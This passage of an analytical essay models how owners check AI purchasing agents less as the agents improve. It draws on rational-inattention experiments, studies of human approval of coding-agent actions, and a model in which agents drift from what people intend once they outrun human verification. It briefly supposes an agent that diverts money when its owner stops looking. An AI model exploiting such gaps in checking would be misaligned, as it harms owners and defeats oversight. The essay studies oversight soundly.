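With the perfect $4 check, undetected divergence jumped from zero to 2% when the agent crossed the threshold. With a steady search, it stayed at 0.5%. With a rationally inattentive owner, it rose gradually, peaked where the owner stopped looking, and then fell.

The flat line and the hump are more closely related than they seem. In the version of Lijo's model where the checker stops at the first error, the drafts that pass also carry a constant risk. But that checker never rejects a clean draft, so *q*_high is 100%. With that value, the formula above reproduces the slight rise in undetected divergence found for that version. The hump becomes steep only when the owner also blocks many good purchases on suspicion. At a divergence rate of 30%, the owner in the table blocks 37 good purchases to catch 28 divergent ones.

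How much any of this matters depends on the price of attention, as the agent that improves from 5% to 1% shows.

| Price of attention, λ | *q*_low | *q*_high | Undetected at 5% | Undetected at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 5.8% | 42.9% | 5% | 1% |
| $50 | 1.2% | 63.6% | 1.1% | 1% |
| $20 | 0.004% | 91.8% | 0.004% | 0.004% |

At $100, the owner was already approving everything from the older agent, so the improvement removes four fifths of the unseen divergence. At $50, as the agent's divergence rate falls from 5%, undetected divergence rises slightly, peaks at 1.2% and ends a little below where it started. At $20, undetected divergence rises, but it affects only about one purchase in 24,000. The claim that better agents leave more unseen divergence therefore matters only when attention is expensive enough for the losses to be significant and the older agent was bad enough that the owner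 was still looking at its purchases.

As attention becomes more expensive, the bounds approach 20%, the rate at which approving everything without checking breaks even. So with these stakes, the peak can never exceed 20%, whatever attention costs.

### Why the owner still comes out ahead

The earlier proof that a better agent cannot raise the owner's costs assumed that a given amount of checking costs the same at every divergence rate. The entropy cost breaks that assumption, so the result needs another argument. Matějka and McKay show that the owner's net value, after paying for attention, is the highest value over *p* of

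(1 − *q*) × λ ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(*g*/λ)) + *q* × λ ln(1 − *p* + *p*e^(−*L*/λ))

For any *p*, the first logarithm is at least as large as the second, because a good purchase is worth more than a divergent one. Lowering *q* shifts weight from the second to the first, so the total cannot fall. The owner can then choose a new *p* if that raises the total further. In the table, net value rises at every step, even when undetected divergence also rises.

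This depends on the form of the cost. Matějka and McKay contrast their model with one by Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld, in which the decision maker controls only the precision of a signal. In that model, better payoffs can make it harder for the decision maker to tell which situation they are in, and can leave them worse off.

Outside help can also worsen decisions by making people less attentive. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) finds that AI advice given before a person puts effort into checking can lower gross utility, the value of the decisions before subtracting the effort of attention. An accurate free warning cannot lower gross utility for the purchasing owner, who chooses only between approving and blocking. With more options or more ways for a purchase to go wrong, the owner might check less and make worse decisions.

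### What people did when the bad case became rarer

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested whether people behave this way. They showed 54 people a screen of 100 balls, of which either 47 or 53 were red, and asked which it was. Participants could earn $10 for a right answer. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be right every time.

Each participant did the task 50 times at each of four settings and knew the odds in advance. The probability of the 53-ball case was 50%, 40%, 25% or 15%, depending on the setting. That case represents a divergence, and a miss is a trial in which it occurs but the participant gives the other answer.

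| Probability of the rarer case | Share of those cases missed | Misses per trial | Wrong alarms, share of the common case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 14.5% | 23% |
| 40% | 38% | 15.2% | 12% |
| 25% | 40% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 15% | 51% | 7.7% | 9% |

People noticed less as the bad case became rarer. They missed 51% of bad cases when these were rarest, compared with 29% at even odds, which supports the second step of the argument. But misses per trial, which correspond to undetected divergence per purchase, almost halved overall. They rose only once, from 14.5% to 15.2%, and that rise is too small to base a conclusion on.

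Looking at the screen also stopped improving accuracy. When the rarer case had a probability of 15%, participants gave the wrong answer in about 15% of all trials. Someone who never looked and always named the likelier case would have done just as well.

The theory predicts a much larger hump in misses for a single average person. Someone with the group's accuracy at even odds should miss the rarer case in 20% of trials when its probability is 40%. At the two lower probabilities, that person should stop looking and therefore miss it in 25% and 15% of trials. The actual figures were 15%, 10% and 8%.

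Part of the gap arises because the 54 people differed. At even odds, some barely looked and others were almost always right. Dean and Neligh used each person's accuracy to calculate how rare the rarer case had to be before that person should stop looking. 14 of the 54 should have stopped before it fell to 40%, while 16 were accurate enough that they should still have been looking at 15%. Each person may have a hump, but the humps peak at different rates, so averaging flattens them. The same would happen across a population of owners, so total unseen losses could fall steadily while some owners' losses rose.

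People also kept looking when, according to the theory, they should have stopped. Among those whose accuracy at even odds clearly implied that they should give up, only 33% to 46% did so completely, depending on the setting. Among those who should have kept looking, 3% to 14% gave up. The theory correctly predicts which group gives up more often, but the difference between the groups is much smaller than it predicts.

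Its other half did better. Among people who should have kept looking, Dean and Neligh compared the reliability of their answers with that of the same people's answers at even odds, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference. Dean reports the same error rates in his lecture and rates the invariance prediction "okay(ish)".

The experiment only loosely resembles delegated spending. Either mistake cost the participants $10, whereas a missed divergence costs the purchasing owner four times as much as a wrongly blocked purchase. The participants also knew the exact odds, and even the rarest case occurred in 15% of trials, far more often than most owners would tolerate.

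### How the entropy cost fared

Other parts of the study fit the entropy formula less well. In one, 52 people did a harder version of the task, with 49 or 51 red balls, for a prize of 5 to 95 "probability points", each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. At 5 points, people were right 67% of the time. If entropy sets the cost of attention, the 67% figure determines λ, and accuracy should exceed 99% at 40 points. It was 71% at 40 points and 75% at 95.

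This failure appears even within one person's results, where averaging over people with different costs can't exaggerate it. Dean and Neligh compared accuracy at 221 pairs of reward levels, each pair from a single person. In 66 pairs, accuracy rose significantly less than the formula predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. Caplin and Dean had found the same weak response to rewards in an earlier experiment, even after allowing for participants' risk aversion.

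This weakness matters mostly for owners' expensive purchases. In the model, doubling both *g* and *L* has the same effect as halving λ, so it cuts the risk in approved purchases from 5.8% to 1.2%. If owners respond to higher stakes as weakly as the participants did, their large purchases will carry more unseen risk than the model implies.

A last experiment varied how close the number of red balls was to a dividing line of 50. People made more mistakes near the line. With entropy costs, they should do equally well whether a screen has 51 red balls or 60, because the right answer and the payoff are the same. An owner would likewise find it easier to spot a ticket for the wrong month than one for the wrong day, though either may be useless.

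People's attention also changed with the incentives. Their accuracy rose with the reward, and adding a new option could make them look more. In another part of the study, 28 people chose between a safe payment and a second option that paid slightly more in one case and slightly less in the other. Few bothered to find out which case applied. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid 100 points in one case and nothing in the other. This made looking worthwhile, and people who looked sometimes discovered that the second option was best. When the second option paid more than the safe payment, people chose it 56% of the time, up from 28% without the third option. Similarly, an owner who opens an order to check one costly item may notice a small error that would not have been worth opening the order to find.

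Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyzed several such experiments to test the rival idea that people have a fixed capacity for attention and can only redirect it. They rejected this idea for tasks in which people judged the colors of balls, counted balls or recognized shapes. They found no strong evidence against it when people judged angles, a task in which they may reach the limit of their eyesight even for a small reward. A limit on an owner's total attention is a separate matter that becomes important as the number of purchases grows.

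### What replaces it, and whether the hump survives

In the published version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023) also reject attention costs that are linear in entropy. Their preferred replacement uses a more flexible measure of uncertainty, so accuracy can rise slowly as rewards increase, and it treats similar cases as harder to tell apart. Dean scores the models on the reward and dividing-line experiments together, using a measure that penalizes extra parameters. Lower is better, and the replacement scores 397 while the entropy model scores 1,681.

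The hump does not depend on entropy, because its formula follows from the constant risk in approved purchases. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2022) shows that this property identifies a class of attention costs, in which the cost of a look depends on how far it moves the owner's beliefs on average. The replacement for entropy belongs to this class. It would change the two bounds, and so the height of the peak, but undetected divergence would still rise between the bounds as the agent improved.

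Some plausible costs lie outside the class. One raises the entropy cost to a power, so each further bit of attention costs more than the one before. In the experiment with changing odds, Dean and Neligh found that this cost best described the behavior of 43% of participants, more than any other model. *Attention elasticities and invariant information costs* (2021) describes another cost under which the risk is not constant. For owners with such costs, the amount of undetected divergence between the bounds must be worked out case by case.

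*Experimental Cost of Information* (Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini, 2022) raises a more basic difficulty by showing that a cost based on beliefs is often inconsistent with a model in which people pay for the test itself, as the owner does with the $4 check. The conflict matters most in games, where beliefs depend on what others do. The hump is therefore more credible for an agent that makes honest mistakes at a steady rate than for one that diverts money when the owner looks away.

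The theory also assumes that owners know what their own attention costs. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make demanding tasks easier. People paid more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood their own attention costs. Practice and feedback did not necessarily correct this. An owner who made the same mistake would pay too little for a clearer order page.

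Experts seem to allocate their attention better. In *A Check for Rational Inattention*, Howard (2024) used millions of online chess moves to compare what players gain by thinking longer about a move with what they lose by having less time later. Strong players balanced the two, while weak players spent too long on their moves. An inexperienced owner may well check too much rather than too little.

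### When the agent has to pay attention too

So far we have described the agent only by its divergence rate. But an agent that chooses purchases also has to decide how closely to study them, and it weighs that effort against its own rewards.

Suppose an employee who decides whether to approve purchases receives a tenth of the gain or loss, so that a good purchase earns him $5 and a bad one costs him $20. With λ = $100, his lower bound is 18%, compared with 5.8% for an owner who bears the full stakes. If 10% of the purchases on offer are bad, the owner would look and let through 5.1 bad purchases per 100, while the employee would approve everything and let through all ten. If the employee received the bonus but paid no penalty, his lower bound would be 100%, and he would approve every purchase.

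Lindbeck and Weibull (2020), in *Delegation of investment decisions, and optimal remuneration of agents*, study contracts for an owner who wants a manager to investigate a project before investing in it, but cannot see how much the manager investigated or what he learned. The manager may invest "blind" if his pay gives him more reason to invest than to find out whether he should. To prevent this, a contract that pays him a bonus for success must also impose a real loss on him for failure.

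In *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, Li and Yang (2020) study an owner who bears the cost of attention. The owner decides how finely to sort an agent's performance data into categories, such as "acceptable" and "poor", which then determine the agent's pay. A more informative sorting costs the owner more, and when monitoring becomes more expensive, the owner may do better to evaluate several agents as a group. This owner monitors so that effort earns a reward. If the owner stopped because the agent was working well, the agent would lose the reason to work well. The purchasing owner, by contrast, monitors to stop bad orders and can ignore an agent that rarely makes one.

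Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Multi-Agent Simulations Using Rationally Inattentive Reinforcement Learning*, simulated managers and employees who learned by trial and error. The managers incurred an entropy-based penalty for using information about the employees. The effect of inattention depended on which information carried the penalty. Some kinds of inattention led managers to pay more, which made employees better off, while others made employees worse off by leading them to work harder.

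## What growing volume does to undetected losses

The comparisons so far were mostly per purchase, but the owner pays for divergence in total. An owner who checks nothing loses

*N* × *q* × *L*

a month, where *N* is the number of purchases, *q* the divergence rate and *L* the loss from one uncaught divergence. This total grows only if volume and stakes together grow by a larger factor than the divergence rate shrinks.

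With 100 purchases a month and a rate of 1%, the owner loses $200. If the rate halves to 0.5%, the loss stays at $200 for 200 purchases but rises to $1,000 for 1,000 purchases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a public agency, where harmful approvals rise by half if AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate.

The gains from delegation grow as well. After losses, 100 purchases leave the owner with $4,750 and 1,000 leave $48,750.

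A better agent helps less when the owner still searches every order. In the steady search described earlier, undetected divergence stayed at 0.5% of purchases whether the agent diverged in 3% or 1.5% of them. If that improvement leads the owner to delegate twice as much, total undetected divergence doubles.

These totals are averages, and losses in a single month can be far higher. If divergences happen independently, 1,000 purchases a month at a 0.5% rate produce about five divergences, and few months are much worse. But one faulty update could make every order wrong at once. An agent that gets every order right for 199 months and every order wrong in the 200th also averages 0.5%. In that bad month, the owner loses $20,000 with 100 purchases and $200,000 with 1,000.

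### More purchases, larger purchases, harder purchases

Cheaper delegation encourages more of it. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes the Jevons paradox: using a resource more efficiently need not reduce total consumption, because the lower cost attracts new demand. It also notes that this is not a law, since the rebound depends on how strongly demand responds.

One response to a better agent is to delegate more purchases of the same kind. To cover the expected loss, an unchecked purchase has to be worth about $2 to the owner at a divergence rate of 1%, but only about $1 at 0.5%, so smaller purchases become worth delegating.

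Scientific publishing offers some evidence that volume grows when work becomes easier to produce. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites an estimate that researchers who adopted language models produced 24% to 89% more manuscripts, depending on their field and background. Submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, though they had also grown substantially the year before. Unlike a journal, which cannot choose how many papers people send it, an owner decides how much to delegate. Naito applies the argument about overloaded review only to institutions that have to accept work from anyone.

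Another response is to raise the agent's spending limit, which raises the loss from each divergence. The larger loss also makes checking more worthwhile, so the problem partly corrects itself. If an uncaught divergence costs $1,000 instead of $200, the checking threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%, and an owner whose agent diverges in 0.5% of purchases resumes the $4 check.

Volume has no such effect, because the number of purchases does not enter the threshold. An owner for whom checking one purchase is not worth $4 has no reason to spend $4,000 checking a thousand like it. The undetected loss cannot exceed $4 per purchase, but the total can keep growing as the owner delegates more.

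The owner may also hand over harder tasks, which can raise the divergence rate again. Suppose the agent's divergence rate on the 100 routine orders falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the owner adds 20 travel bookings a month, of which 5% diverge. Checking a booking means searching for other flights and hotels, which takes $15 of the owner's time. The threshold for checking bookings is therefore 7.5%, so the owner leaves them unchecked. Undetected divergences rise from 1 to 1.5 a month, and the average divergence rate rises from 1% to 1.25%, even though the agent has improved on routine orders.

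People may hand over hard tasks too readily. In slides for a 2026 machine-learning conference, Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which workers relied more on AI advice for harder tasks, where the advice was less accurate. They also cite evidence that people supervise AI less under a heavy load, when its errors need more scrutiny.

This can be hard to spot in a firm's accounts. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) proposes a ratio for software teams called the "Verification Tax", which divides the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework by the cost of generating the code. A high ratio may mean the agent is attempting work beyond its reliability. But the ratio also rises when the agent gets cheaper, even if checking is no harder. If running the agent costs $1 per order and checking costs $4, the ratio is 4. If the agent's cost falls to 10 cents and checking still costs $4,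 the ratio is 40.

### One hour a month

So far, the owner could check any number of purchases, each taking $4 worth of time. Suppose instead that the owner has only one hour a month for checking and each check takes two minutes. The owner can then check 30 purchases a month, which is 30% of 100 purchases but only 3% of 1,000.

Naito's general condition is that the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs must fit within the reviewers' available time. Otherwise reviewers skip some items or rush them all. Naito calls this an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, but for a single owner it follows from arithmetic.

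A busier month makes an extra minute of checking more valuable when purchases differ and the owner can tell which are risky. When all purchases are alike, it doesn't, because every check is equally likely to find a divergence. In the earlier example, one order in ten was unusual, and unusual orders diverged 12% of the time, compared with 0.5% for routine orders. An owner with one hour then does best as follows.

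| Purchases | Unusual orders | Unusual orders checked | Undetected, in total | Undetected, per purchase | Unseen loss | Loss that two more minutes would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45% | $90 | $1 |
| 300 | 30 | 30 | 1.35 | 0.45% | $270 | $1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 30 | 12.9 | 1.29% | $2,580 | $24 |

With 100 purchases, the owner needs only 20 minutes to check the unusual orders and skips the routine ones, since checking those costs more than it saves. With 300, checking the unusual orders takes the full hour. With 1,000, the owner skips 70 unusual orders, and undetected divergence per purchase nearly triples although the agent has not changed. Even if both of the agent's divergence rates halve, the owner loses $1,290 a month at 1,000 purchases, compared with $90 at 100.

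Unseen divergence rises here even though the claim's second step, in which the owner relaxes, does not occur. The owner checks 30 orders a month instead of ten.

With a second hour, the owner could make another 30 checks, which would take $120 worth of time and prevent $720 of losses. A sensible owner would therefore try to find that hour. A hard limit describes a household less well than a firm, where the number of trained reviewers is fixed, at least for a few months.

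The owner could instead check more orders briefly. Huang and colleagues assume that the cost of checking rises faster and faster with the share of errors caught, so brief checks are good value. But with the $1 search from the earlier example and a divergence rate of 1%, the best plan is about 21 seconds per order, which adds up to 35 minutes for 100 orders and almost six hours for 1,000. An owner who spreads one hour over 1,000 orders has 3.6 seconds for each, and the catch rate falls from 50% to 11%. The real catch rate would be lower, because just opening an order takes longer than 3.6 seconds.

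Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application. With less time, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. A count of approvals would not reveal that the examiners had become less careful. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about software, noting that the amount of code that passes a human approval step does not show how closely anyone read it.

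Losses can also grow faster than the number of unchecked purchases if one error leads to another. For example, an agent that orders the wrong printer may go on to buy ink for it every month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a conceptual model in which the harm from each unreviewed action is multiplied by 1 + β*a*, where *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews and β is how readily errors spread. The paper does not estimate β from data, but one of the values it uses for illustration is 1.5. At that value, if an agent diverges in 0.5% of purchases and its owner checks 30 at random, the unseen loss is about $144 a month with 100 purchases and $2,381 with 1,000, so a tenfold rise in volume raises the loss about 17-fold.

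### Whether reviewers can keep up

Naito shows that hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if an institution's work grows by a constant percentage while its capacity grows by a constant amount. When the work grows 30% a year and capacity would otherwise stay flat, doubling capacity delays the problem by 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the work by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. These results assume that growth continues, but a household will at some point run out of things to buy.

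Journals are already having trouble recruiting reviewers. In a large submission system whose data Achim cites, researchers accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, which implies that the number accepted stayed about the same or rose a little. A fairly fixed supply of reviewing seems to be spread over more papers, rather than reviewers withdrawing in large numbers.

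In Achim's own model, the supply of reviewing could shrink because editors cannot see a paper's quality. They rely partly on its scope, since ambitious work is hard for weak researchers to imitate. When AI makes imitation easier, editors must demand even broader papers or give up telling strong researchers from weak ones. Broader papers take longer to review, and reviewers spend more of their time on weak work. Reviewers in the model volunteer according to how much their time contributes to science, so beyond some point they offer no more time and may offer less. If editors could see quality directly, the same AI would never reduce the supply of reviewing or the amount of verified knowledge.

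A firm's capacity to check its agent can also shrink because the agent changes. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) tests AI systems on 32 constructed cases in credit, trading, money-laundering control and portfolio rebalancing. Updates by an outside provider could leave a firm unable to reproduce its earlier checks, even though its own policies had not changed. Ordinary audit indicators could then overstate how much the firm could still verify.

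### Catalini, Hui and Wu's model

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument about the shortage of reviewers to the whole economy. They argue that as artificial general intelligence (AGI) approaches, growth will depend less on what AI can do than on how much of its work people can verify. Their model compares two costs.

1. Tasks range from easy to hard to automate. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power and knowledge, and firms automate it when this cost is below the wage. As computing power grows, automation eventually reaches every task.
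2. The cost of verifying a task is *wt*/*S*. Here *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth to come out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds and a bad investment after years.
3. People verify a task only if this cost is below *B*, the most they are willing to pay.
4. Some tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms may use agents for them anyway. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone".

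The harmful output that gets through is

(1 − τ)(1 − *s*)*A*

where *A* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share of it that people can affordably verify, and τ (tau) is alignment, the degree to which agents do what people intend. With 1 − τ as the divergence rate and *s* as the catch rate, this is the same formula as *Nq*(1 − *c*), the total undetected divergence of the purchasing owner.

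How fast unverified work grows depends on whether the tasks that are easy to verify are also easier to automate. Suppose half of all tasks are easy to verify. If they are also the half that is easier to automate, automation can spread to 50% of tasks with everything verified. When it reaches 80%, three eighths of the automated work is unverified. If the easily verified tasks are instead spread evenly across tasks that are easy and hard to automate, half of the automated work is unverified however far automation spreads. The first pattern fits the economists' observation that early AI products, such as chat and image generators, caught on where people could judge the output within seconds.

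The model is more pessimistic than the volume condition alone because it also makes agents less aligned as they outrun human checking. For a constant gap, alignment settles at

τ = *T* / (*T* + ηΔ)

where *T* is the share of human time spent on steering and verifying, Δ is the share of tasks that agents can do minus the share that people can verify, and η (eta) is how sensitive alignment is to that gap. With *T* = 0.1 and η = 1, widening the gap from 0.1 to 0.3 cuts alignment from 0.5 to 0.25. The divergence rate therefore rises as delegation spreads, which is the opposite of an agent that keeps improving. These values only illustrate the formula, as the paper does not estimate η. If agents become more reliable instead, harmful output grows only if the volume of unverified work grows faster than the divergence rate falls.

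Verification also gets more expensive in the model because people learn to verify by doing routine work, which agents take over. If routine work halves and nobody practices otherwise, experience eventually halves and, at a fixed wage, the cost of verifying doubles. In an extension, the economists let experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so verification by a more experienced person costs more. If wages worked that way across the whole economy, a general loss of experience would make verification cheaper per task, contrary to the main model.

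The fixed budget *B* also matters. The maximum value of a check to the purchasing owner falls when the agent improves and rises when it gets worse, so an informed owner would check more as drift grows. The main model takes both *B* and wages as given, though the paper discusses how liability could raise *B*.

In the model, unverified work also adds nothing to the economy's productive capacity, even when the agent did it correctly. This assumption fits the purchasing owner poorly. At an error rate of 0.5%, 995 of 1,000 unchecked purchases are right, and each of those is worth $50. The assumption makes more sense for work that is useless until someone vouches for it, such as a safety certificate.

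Much of the harm the paper describes falls on people other than those who deploy the agents. An owner who bears the whole of each $200 loss stops checking when the divergence rate falls below 2%, but one who bears only $50 of it stops below 8%. With 100 purchases and a rate of 5%, the second owner sensibly checks nothing and loses $250 a month, while others lose $750. The earlier proof that an informed owner gains from a better agent does not cover losses to others.

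### Cheaper ways to check

The bottleneck may affect less work than the economists suggest. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2026), it exists where mistakes do serious harm and are hard to observe, but AI can speed up work where errors do little harm and outputs are easy to test.

Some tests have become very cheap. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes software that checks whether a cited article supports a claim, for about 1.2 cents per citation. If a perfect check of a purchase cost that little, 1,000 checks would cost about $12, and the owner would check every order unless the agent diverged less than once in 16,000 purchases. The citation checker makes mistakes, though, and its developers recommend it for screening.

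A computer can completely check a requirement that people can state exactly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person directing a group of AI agents used a proof checker to prove a theorem from 1990 about a network, and submitted a chip design based on it for manufacture within weeks. At that speed, the paper argues, machine verification is a net gain rather than an overhead. An owner's software could likewise check a size, a date or a price limit, but it would have more trouble with a vague request such as "somewhere nice near the beach".

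Catalini and colleagues agree that some work, such as mathematical proofs, is easy to verify. But they count any check that software can perform as automated work, so their "verification" covers only checks that nobody has yet automated. Verification is therefore a bottleneck partly by definition. Better tools can still shrink the bottleneck, and the paper recommends investing in them. According to MIT Sloan, Catalini considers this investment more realistic than limiting AI to assisting people, given the competitive pressure to deploy it.

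Tools can also help the owner choose which orders to check. Suppose 1,000 orders contain five divergences, and a filter flags four of them along with 1% of the good orders. The owner then has about 14 flagged orders to examine, which takes 28 minutes. If the filter instead flags 5% of the good orders, the owner can examine only 30 of about 54 flagged orders within the hour and catches about two of the five divergences.

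A filter also misses some kinds of error. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags possible mistakes in the main US food assistance program, assuming that 80% of flags are right. Even when the software found every error it could detect, only 21 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number rose to 27 when staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

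*Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) derives limits on how much such screening can gain from a fixed number of careful checks. The benefit grows at most with the square root of the number of items screened. Ten times as many orders therefore yield at most about 3.2 times the benefit, while the number of divergences grows tenfold if the divergence rate stays the same. The benefit can grow even more slowly when careful checks are very scarce. Screening many more orders then helps substantially only if a few of them look far more suspicious than the rest, such as an order from an unknown seller at ten times the usual price.

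Software that checks an agent's every step also costs money. In tests of coding agents, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) puts the cost at 2.1 to 3.9 times that of an unchecked run. Checking only some steps costs about as much as an unchecked run if the checks are rare or make the run much shorter. For the owner of a shopping agent, checking every step could be much cheaper than checking in person, even at the highest multiple. If an order costs 10 cents to process, the software would add 29 cents, while the owner's own check costs $4.

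*Judgement in the Age of Jev* suggests that cheap checks may also lead people to check more, for example by evaluating an agent's work continuously instead of once at the end. It calls this a hypothesis and adds that routine checks could become plentiful while careful judgment of high-stakes cases stays scarce. The owner would then still miss the badly chosen hotel, despite catching nearly every wrong quantity.

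### A larger total and a smaller share

Total losses can rise while the loss per dollar spent falls. When the owner goes from 100 purchases at 1% to 1,000 at 0.5%, the unseen loss grows from $200 to $1,000, but the loss per purchase falls from $2 to $1. If the average order stays the same size, the share of spending lost also halves. Losses fall from 4% to 2% of what the good purchases are worth.

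Achim reaches a similar conclusion about science. Cheaper research can reduce the amount of verified knowledge and still raise total economic surplus, because the research costs less to produce.

If an owner bears all the losses and receives all the gains, a larger total loss is usually no reason to delegate less, but it can be if the owner cannot afford a bad month. Naito argues that in fields such as medicine and patent law, the absolute number of serious failures is what counts, so a lower error rate does not make up for more harmful decisions. The absolute number is also what counts for anyone who shares the losses but not the gains. If $150 of every $200 loss falls on other people, their monthly loss rises from $150 to $750 when the owner expands to 1,000 purchases, while the owner gains another $44,600.

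## Whether people check AI agents less as the agents improve

In the models from the last three sections, an owner who knows the agent has improved often checks it less. The evidence on whether people do this comes mostly from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents in large numbers. A programmer whose agent runs commands on a computer can approve each action, check occasionally, or let the agent work unchecked, much like an owner whose agent makes purchases.

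### How much programmers approve without looking

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked most users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people who signed up after September 19, 2025 used full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

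Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. An owner whose agent makes purchases would be making the same switch if they stopped confirming each order and instead canceled an occasional one after seeing the receipt.

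Users often interrupt for reasons other than correcting the agent, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more input. So the extra interruptions may replace only part of the checking that users gave up.

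Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. When the agent did ask for permission, users approved 97% of requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans it presented for the work.

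Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. The 97% approval rate also doesn't by itself show that people checked carelessly, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, someone who read every one carefully would approve just as many. To judge how well people checked, we would also need to know how many of the requests were bad.

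In a separate Anthropic experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what, and they worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk.

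### More experience or a better agent

Automatic approval rises with the user's experience, but the second step of the claim is about the agent's reliability. People with 750 sessions behind them have learned what the agent can do and have set it up to their liking. They probably also liked it more from the start than people who gave up after 20 sessions. Because Anthropic kept improving the product, their later sessions also ran on a better agent, and the figures by experience don't separate the effect of that improvement from the others.

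Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that regular users were building trust and trying more ambitious work. But the increase would also be smooth if users took a few weeks to notice that a model had improved.

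Anthropic's figures for its own staff come closer to testing the claim because they include a measure of reliability. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But interventions can fall even if people check just as much. A purchasing owner who checks all 100 orders each month might cancel five from the older agent and only one from the improved agent, while still checking every order.

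### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment can change the AI's accuracy while keeping people's experience the same. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for each one. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

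He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with AI recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and told them which they would get. The first 12 applications were practice, and the recruiters got feedback after each one. The table shows his estimates for the other 32, leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| AI recommendations that were right | Recommendations followed | Time per application | Correct decisions |
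|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| More than 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and they followed its advice more often. This is the best evidence here for the second step. But the effect stopped there. Recruiters who knew their AI was almost never wrong could have copied its answers in a second or two each, but they still took 19 seconds and overruled it 15% of the time. People in Dean and Neligh's laboratory also kept looking when it was no longer worthwhile.

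The evidence for the third step is much weaker. Recruiters made the wrong decision about 25% of the time with either of the imperfect AIs, and the one-point difference between the two could easily be chance. Dell'Acqua finds that recruiters did worse with the 85% AI on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that difference is on the edge of statistical significance. With the near-perfect AI, wrong decisions fell to 15%. Not all of these wrong decisions were undetected divergence, since some recruiters overruled good advice.

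Dell'Acqua also has a model in which a better AI can lead to worse decisions. As with the full $4 check, a person who makes the effort always gets the answer right. No errors get through if the AI is useless, because people always make the effort, or if it is perfect, because there are no errors to catch. With any AI in between, people sometimes trust it when it is wrong.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. Accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI would have made 85% of the decisions right, about ten points more than the recruiters managed with its help. The recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time but didn't improve on its accuracy either. The purchasing owner can't make decisions worse by checking, because the $4 check is always right. But an owner who judges purchases less well than the agent can.

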